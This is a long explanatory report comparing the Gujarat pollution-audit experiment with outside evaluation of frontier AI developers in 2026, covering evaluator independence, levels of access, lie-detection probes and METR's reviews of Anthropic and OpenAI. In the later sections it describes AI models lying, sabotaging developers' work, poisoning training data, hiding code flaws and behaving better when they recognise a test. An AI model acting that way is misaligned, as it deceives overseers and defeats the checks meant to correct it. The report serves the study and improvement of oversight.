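The old system was largely corrupt. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit, whereas the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

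The new system cut these false reports by about 80% but did not end them. 39% of the particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. These firms reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the result. Duflo and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But in Gujarat, at least, auditors became much more truthful once the incentives changed.

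Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. If the highest 1% of readings are capped, the difference shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

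Compliance with the law hardly improved. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, probably because the regulator acted against them most often. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases, so those plants had little to fear from an honest auditor.

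The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped under the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it to the plant. Re-checks alone would do little if a reputation for leniency still brought in business. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300.

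In 2015, Gujarat's regulator changed its rules, issuing guidelines that require auditors to be assigned at random, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong.

The table compares both Gujarat systems with METR's work inside Anthropic.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
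|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The plant | A random draw | Anthropic invites METR |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | METR takes no money from developers |
| Who sets the scope | Regulations | Regulations | METR, within the access that Anthropic gives |
| Who controls the report | The auditor files it with the plant and the regulator | The same | METR publishes; Anthropic can require some redactions |
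| Future work | The plant can hire another auditor | The plant has no say | Anthropic can choose not to continue |

The experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and given future work. It did not change scope or publication, because regulations already fixed what auditors measured and who received the report. It is strong evidence that auditors slant their findings to favor clients who can drop them, but it provides little evidence about editorial control, which AI developers and evaluators were arguing over in 2026.

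The Gujarat remedy would also be harder to apply to AI. Two teams measuring the same wastewater ten days apart can expect similar numbers, but two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about how likely a model is to sabotage its developer's work. Random assignment also needs many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, while very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year at a time when a client is complex and takes a long time to understand. This would suit an AI developer, provided the developer could not end the assignment early.

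### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 13 October Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the private negotiations, reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

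The companies were worried about trade secrets. An embedded evaluator may learn how a developer trains its models, then go to work for a rival. Reuters described two precautions under discussion. Developers' employees would watch the embedded teams at work, and an evaluator embedded at one lab could not work at another at the same time.

Having a colleague present when employees talk to an evaluator and limiting each evaluator to one lab are reasonable precautions against theft, but both would make evaluators less independent. Employees may speak less frankly in front of a colleague. An evaluator that can work at only one lab has more to lose by offending it, because it can't turn to another developer for fees or access.

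Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information an evaluator needs to judge risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. One example is how much a developer's models speed up its own research, which both competitors and people worried that AI progress is getting out of control would want to know. METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic dealt with this subject.

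Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reported that, according to the sources, both labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications. It said it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

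OpenAI's description is compatible with editorial independence if the cuts really are limited to secrets. Anthropic's sign-off right over new firms is harder to reconcile with Amodei's words. New firms may well make mistakes about unfamiliar models, but a developer can correct those by commenting on a draft, without a veto. New firms are also the evaluators most likely to give in to a developer, because they have no reputation in the field and want the next contract.

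A narrower right to remove only specified kinds of information, such as details of training methods, would protect most of a developer's secrets. The evaluator could still publish its conclusion and disclose that cuts had been made, so readers would lose some evidence but would know it was missing. Some labs may already accept much looser terms. Stan describes a contract that Reuters saw. According to the contract, the labs already using it let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent.

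### Evaluators' ties to the people they judge

An evaluator that takes no fee and has full publication rights may still be too close to the industry. Curi reported in September 2026 that some White House officials and AI executives think this of the existing evaluators. Critics singled out people at METR for their ties to the companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement regard AI as a grave danger.

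METR had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating what models can do.

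The timing rebuts the charge that an investigator was examining a company while their spouse sat on its foundation's board, but it doesn't quite settle whether anyone knew during the investigation that the appointment was likely. The second reply is sound, since somebody who has never trained a large model will miss things that a former Anthropic researcher would notice. But it only explains why these ties are common and doesn't show that they are harmless. A former employee may still have friends at the company or hope to go back.

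The two accusations also imply opposite biases. Ties to the companies might make an evaluator too lenient, while a prior belief that AI is extremely dangerous might make it too severe. These biases won't cancel out. Refusing developers' money, as METR does, addresses only the first. A non-profit still needs funding, and people who fund AI safety work often have firm opinions about how dangerous AI is.

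Some conflicts are easy to manage: an evaluator can keep a board member's spouse off the relevant case, or bar former employees from reviewing their old employer for a year or two. Shared beliefs are harder to manage, because nearly everyone who knows enough to judge a frontier model already has a view on the danger. Publishing the evidence helps, since sceptical readers can then check whether the conclusion follows. It would also help to have a second evaluator with different sympathies review the same evidence.

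### Government evaluators and political direction

Government evaluators don't need a developer's fees, and their staff don't have to win the next contract. They do answer to politicians.

The US government's AI evaluator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the Trump administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre.

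ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, added that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke on condition of anonymity. The centre had no permanent leader. Its director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

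Critics fear that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions, or alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. They can point to Trump's request in September that the leading AI companies do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration has not said how it will monitor them. Semafor reported that organisations on both the left and the right had asked the administration to release its AI security framework, which it had declined to make public.

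Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. An evaluator with too few staff depends on developers to tell it where to look, so a larger budget could make CAISI more independent of the companies even as it became less independent of the White House.

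But more money would not resolve the complaint that CAISSI has stopped publishing. The Associated Press compared CAISSI with the federal road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Car buyers can look at those results whatever they think of the president. The Associated Press did not identify any CAISSI finding that the White House had altered, and the published reports do not establish why the centre stopped publishing. But as long as it publishes nothing, outsiders are unlikely to notice if political pressure changes its findings.

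## How much an auditor needs to see

Even an auditor who is free to publish may have seen too little to reach a useful conclusion. One developer might let outsiders question a finished chatbot for a few days, while another might open its models, records and offices to them for months. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: how deeply the auditor can examine the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the auditor has.

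Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator can run its existing tests in a week, but with more than 20 working days it can also design new tests for that model and repeat any tests that went wrong.

### From answers to company records

Consider again the developer who claims that its new model will not help a beginner make a dangerous virus.

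An auditor who sees *answers only* can ask for help with the virus in many different ways and find out how the model responds. Researchers call this *black-box* access. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every audit needs at least this much, because the answers are concrete evidence about the system itself. Auditors don't always get this access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not question the main model involved.

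In a product already on sale, filters may hide what the model can do. An auditor can learn more if the developer provides a version without filters or refusals, because testing it shows what would happen if those safeguards failed. Reading the model's written reasoning also helps, since it may show whether the model cannot answer or is declining to.

*Word probabilities* let an auditor see how close the model came to a different answer. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one. Suppose the model begins a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who asks 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing no dangerous answers, but a million users asking the same question would get about 100. An auditor who can see the probabilities could notice the danger after asking once.

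*Activations* are the numbers a model calculates between receiving a question and producing an answer. It calculates them in layers, each using the results of the one before. An auditor who can see activations can check whether an answer fits what happened inside the model. For instance, the auditor could train a detector on the activations behind known lies, then run it on the activations behind an answer that denies any knowledge of viruses. Charnock and colleagues class word probabilities and a partial view of the activations as *grey-box* access.

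*Weights and training data* let an auditor find out what someone else could turn the model into. Someone who stole the weights would probably try to train the refusals away, and an auditor with the weights can measure how much work that takes. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) add in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this *white-box* access allows stronger attacks on the model and more thorough interpretation of its workings. With the training data, an auditor can also check whether the model had already seen the test questions. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not.

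*Company records and interviews* let an auditor find out what the developer does with the model, including whether the filters run on every copy, who approved the release, and what the staff were worried about. METR's November assessment of Anthropic depended on this kind of evidence, because asking Claude questions could not have shown how fast Anthropic was improving its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on data about model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

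Private records can also reveal doubts that a public document leaves out. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

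An auditor can have a lot of one kind of access and little of another. METR saw all these records but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

### How many questions a fairness audit needs

For some audits, the number of questions matters more than the depth of access. Suppose a bank's lending model approves 55% of men and 45% of women, a gap of 0.10. An auditor who doesn't know this sends the model *n* applications from each group and compares the approval rates. The luck of the draw will make the measured gap differ from the true one, typically by an amount called the standard error:

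standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. When both are near one half, each p(1 − p) is about 0.25. With 50 applications per group:

√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = √0.01 = 0.10

The typical error is as large as the gap. Even if the model treated men and women identically, the auditor would measure a gap of 0.10 or more, in one direction or the other, about a third of the time. So the auditor can't tell this real gap from chance. With 5,000 applications per group:

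√(0.25/5,000 + 0.25/5,000) = √0.0001 = 0.01

Now the gap is ten times the standard error, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation. About 400 applications per group would be enough to detect a gap of 0.10 four times out of five. To detect a gap of 0.01 as reliably, the auditor would need about 40,000 per group, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The auditor can run these tests without looking inside the model, provided the bank allows enough queries.

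### Trading access for data and computing power

In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues measured how much auditors gain from three resources: access to the model, data (the number of queries) and computing power. They simulated the auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor may see and learns to give the audit's verdict. They measured computing power by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. Because they knew the right answers, they could measure how much the probe's verdicts improved as they gave it more of each resource. They ran every combination 64 times.

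| | Fairness | False responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must find out | How far apart a model's average predictions are for two groups | Whether the developer reported the model's real response or its response to a different input | Whether a language model's reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small yes-or-no models | 1,500 small yes-or-no models | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
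| Least to most access | The prediction; its raw score; three inner layers | The prediction; its raw score; three inner layers | The reply's text; word probabilities; layers at six depths |
| Number of queries | From 4 up to 100 for each estimate | Between 1 and 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 conversations with each model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

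In the fairness audit, data and computing power mattered most. A larger probe reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees the outputs already has the right kind of information and mainly needs more of it.

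The largest sample in this experiment was 100 queries, or 50 per group, which was too few for the auditor in the bank example. But the probe had an advantage over simple counting, because it had trained on 1,155 similar models whose true gaps the researchers knew. A real auditor will rarely have such models to train on, and should probably plan for the larger samples in the bank example.

The auditor's level of access determined whether the probe could detect false responses. The simulated developer answered each query with the model's response to a similar input that produced the opposite prediction. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it rated a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

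When the probe saw only the prediction, it scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Seeing the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. The layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. With full access, the probe averaged about 0.69 across all query budgets, some of which allowed only one query per model. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. An auditor who suspects this kind of cheating therefore needs to see inside the model, but access alone will not catch every cheat. A developer might also fake the internal numbers, although faking many layers consistently is harder than changing one answer.

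In the lie detection task, a language model had been instructed either to be truthful or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe received the question and the reply, but not those instructions. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each layer farther from the output added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

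Models differed widely around these averages. Using the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where deeper layers kept helping and more conversations could make up for the missing layers. A rule about access that works for one model may therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind but only 0.67 on new kinds. On Llama and Mistral, the probe did no better than guessing when the model deliberately gave a user with harmful intentions a different answer from its usual one. Training on more conversations often made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies, perhaps because they learned details specific to the familiar kind. An auditor can't know in advance how a model will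 lie, so 0.67 is probably the more realistic figure.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and developers could bargain over all three resources. A developer that refuses to reveal activations could offer thousands of extra conversations instead, and a lie detection audit would lose only some of its accuracy. This trade isn't possible for false responses if the auditor sees only predictions, because more data doesn't help. The study covers only three tasks, two of them on tiny models with five inputs each, and the researchers did not test access to weights, training data or company records.

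### AVERI's four assurance levels

Goyal and colleagues ask what an auditor needs for one well-defined question. Brundage and colleagues, in the paper led by AVERI, deal with the broader question of how much confidence an audit of a whole developer should give. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What could escape them | Estimated cost |
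|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; answers from several versions of the model, word probabilities, filters on or off, some company documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs and training data, past incidents, interviews across the company | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; staff not following policy | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
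| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, the training data and all relevant staff | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

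The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level. In an AAL-1 audit, it accepts most of what the company tells it. It might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, it can investigate anything that concerns it, and someone other than the company must pay for the audit. AAL-4 is for situations where the auditor must assume the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need AAL-4 audits to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

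They recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. If heavy investment began soon, they thought AAL-3 could possibly follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. METR's autumn work at Anthropic had the length, records and interviews of an AAL-2 audit, but METR had limited access to unreleased models.

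### Why audit the company

An auditor can be right about a model and wrong about the developer. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen.

A developer runs many models, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wide permissions. An auditor who examines only the main product may miss a more dangerous model. For example, the bioweapon filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms were off for eleven months, and an auditor could have tested the filters on the public Claude during that time and found nothing wrong.

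An auditor's conclusion may no longer hold if the developer gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter the day after the audit, even though the model is the same. Models that are safe separately can also be dangerous in combination. A model might refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out in small steps as part of a system that links many tools.

Finally, a developer may protect its public product well but its model weights badly, so an auditor who found no problems in the product would still know little about the risk that the weights could be stolen.

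For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the developer's models and systems, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because a company that cannot account for its computing power may be running a large training project the auditor doesn't know about. Auditing the whole company costs more, takes longer and exposes far more secrets, which gives developers a stronger reason to object.

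### The developers' objection

Developers' objections about trade secrets, security and privacy each have some basis. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. An auditor who studies the filters learns how to get past them, and a dishonest one could use an unfiltered model to plan a cyberattack. Training data and logs may contain personal information.

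Thieves target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and in May probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. However, Brundage and colleagues mention at least two frontier companies that have had research secrets stolen, so excluding auditors would not make developers' secrets safe.

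Other industries already let outsiders see valuable secrets under controlled conditions. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may study confidential files in a closed room and stay out of business decisions where that information would create a conflict. An AI developer could have auditors work on its premises, on monitored computers with accounts that expire, and show each auditor only what they need. Contracts could make auditors liable for leaks.

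Software can provide some of the same protection. A developer can let auditors run approved analyses of a model's internals without giving them a copy of the weights. In a *secure enclave*, a sealed-off part of a computer, an auditor can run private tests on a private model without either side seeing the other's secrets. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

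These precautions take up staff time, which Charnock and colleagues count as a burden in itself, although they expect that developers can manage it. Extra data is sometimes a less burdensome substitute for access, as the lie detection results suggest. The bank in the fairness example could also allow more queries and keep its model's internals private.

### Auditors with a desk in the building

Embedding evaluators in the company is the most ambitious remedy, because it lets outsiders see a great deal without taking material away. METR's team at Anthropic has internal tools roughly equal to those of the company's own risk teams, according to the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026). Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. The company compares the arrangement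 to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this much access. Outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before release, which is too late to catch risks that arise during training and internal use. How dangerous a model is also depends on whether the company's monitoring works. Apollo argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but METR's pilot at four developers supports the point about internal use.

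An "embedded" auditor can have much less access than an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

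*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected internal evaluations and safety documents. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what it was not shown.

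Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, so interviews are less useful as public evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called the partners credible and welcomed the pilot, but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's commitment. He thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

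The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks every frontier developer to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. That would make it less likely that one evaluator's blind spot goes unnoticed, but more people would know the developer's secrets. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even good access may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or the developer ignores their findings when it makes decisions.

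### When a model recognises the test

According to Cen and Alur, one strength of black-box audits is that the answers faithfully reflect how the system behaves in practice. That holds only if the system behaves the same way when someone is testing it. Language models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, for instance because the situation looks artificial. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated.

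Asking more questions does not solve this problem. A larger sample reduces errors due to chance, but if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, asking 5,000 questions will only measure its test behaviour more precisely. The auditor could look for signs of recognition in the model's activations, though the lie detectors' poor results on unfamiliar lies are a reason for caution.

An auditor can also examine what the model did when nobody was testing it, but this requires records of the model's work inside the company, which outsiders can't get by querying a finished product. Apollo plans to look for attempts at subversion by OpenAI's models when the company uses them internally, and to check whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect the reasoning behind those attempts.

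## What invited reviewers found and what developers changed

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published a review of OpenAI's safety tests, five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and, with the research group Redwood Research, an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The developers agreed to all of this work. METR usually states the terms it worked under and in several cases says what the developer rewrote after seeing a draft, so readers can connect some of its findings to particular changes.

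### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. A developer can tighten the filters on its own chatbot after launch, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied. So OpenAI tested the worst case before release by retraining the model to be as useful as possible for biological and chemical weapons work and for hacking. It wanted to see whether the model would reach the level of danger that its safety framework calls "High". OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the method.

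METR says OpenAI wanted only recommendations that would improve the tests, that concerned catastrophic risk, and that it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could get. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The reviewers read a draft paper on the method, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on an older model, then questioned OpenAI's researchers. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what it published.

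METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so ProtocolQA was the only remaining test keeping a model like o3 from a "High" rating. METR asked for extra checks on it. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. OpenAI also added training data that resembled the test more closely, which made its simulation of an attacker more realistic.

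OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. The rows of METR's own table add up to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

METR does not explain the difference. OpenAI may have counted the recommendation to publish clear criteria for rating a model "High", which METR recorded as only partially addressed. OpenAI adopted about half of the recommendations by either count, but before METR began, it had excluded any that would be slow or expensive. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat advice that threatened a launch date.

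The criteria remained in dispute. OpenAI first told METR that it reached its ratings through a holistic process, weighing test results, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. A pre-registered threshold is fixed before the test so that nobody can change it after seeing the score. But OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them, so METR could not check that they had not changed. METR suggested that developers at least show their thresholds to outside reviewers before the tests begin.

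METR changed none of its conclusions when OpenAI checked the text, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. In that passage, METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft, which OpenAI considers confidential, to show how OpenAI had followed up on the advice about criteria. The two sides still disagreed about that advice, and the cut removed evidence that readers could have used to judge METR's influence.

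Even so, the gpt-oss review clearly changed a test before a release. The evidence goes beyond timing, because OpenAI told METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The other reviewers may also deserve some credit, since OpenAI was acting on their advice too.

### Five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in all five reviews, but its opinion of the supporting arguments varied. For the October 2026 review, the table follows Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

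| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's conclusion | Anthropic's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, internal documents, staff interviews | METR agreed that the risk was low | Mostly adequate |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted drafts, written answers to questions | METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Several weak subclaims |
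| May 2026: automated R&D | The report and some non-public material | METR agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence | Inadequate |
| October 2026: misalignment | The internal report only | METR agreed that the risk was low | METR questioned the method |
| November 2026: automated R&D | The private report and extensive company data | METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold | The public wording on the speed-up could have been more informative |

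"Sabotage" here means a model acting by itself in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, it might poison future models' training data or hide a flaw in code that those models will run on.

The first of the five shows how much a developer may rewrite during a review. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a "significant" issue is one that makes a claim meaningfully less certain without overturning the report's main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version lists three and nine. Some of those final 12 were new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original 23. Anthropic had answered some of the dropped issues in conversation and others by revising its report.

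METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its agreement would depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. METR could not publish the checklist answers, but it did obtain one small disclosure about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models. The public report now mentions that METR saw an estimate of the growth in training compute, though readers still don't have the estimate itself.

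### How the March 2026 review worked

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the team asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, through a shared chat channel and comments on the draft. METR sent Anthropic its own draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March, and METR wrote a second review to cover it. METR published both reviews and recommends the first because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

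METR reviewed each of the five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. It thought publishing any of them would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. Its two minor objections were that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside, and that it had explained another cut as a matter of public safety when operational security was also involved. Readers of the public report therefore had an assessment of the cuts from an outside organisation that had read both versions, although METR did not check whether Anthropic should have included other things it had said only in private.

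Some of those private answers persuaded METR to drop an objection. But Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment, on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

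METR's main objection was that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and behave better than usual. METR also doubted a staff survey that Anthropic used to argue that the model's abilities were limited. Anthropic wrote that none of 16 employees believed the model could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, but five had at first answered that this was likely or already possible and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them.

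After Anthropic's revisions, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one already settled in private correspondence. One of the significant issues concerned the origin of dangerous goals. Anthropic had argued mainly that *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, was unlikely to produce them. METR objected that they could also arise in other stages of training. The objections to the alignment tests and the survey remained, and METR still agreed with the conclusion. The revisions improved the document's wording, and METR states that Anthropic made them in response to its draft and questions.

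One of METR's recommendations would have gone further by changing a safeguard. Anthropic was monitoring about 10% of the activity of Claude Code, its coding agent, and METR advised it to aim for nearly 100%.

Anthropic could also veto the whole review. It used its control over the text only to have METR rephrase one minor issue, because the original wording would have revealed too much about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's.

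All this happened while the model was already on sale. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer advising on the launch itself could not have had that evidence, and so would have had a weaker case for calling the risk very low.

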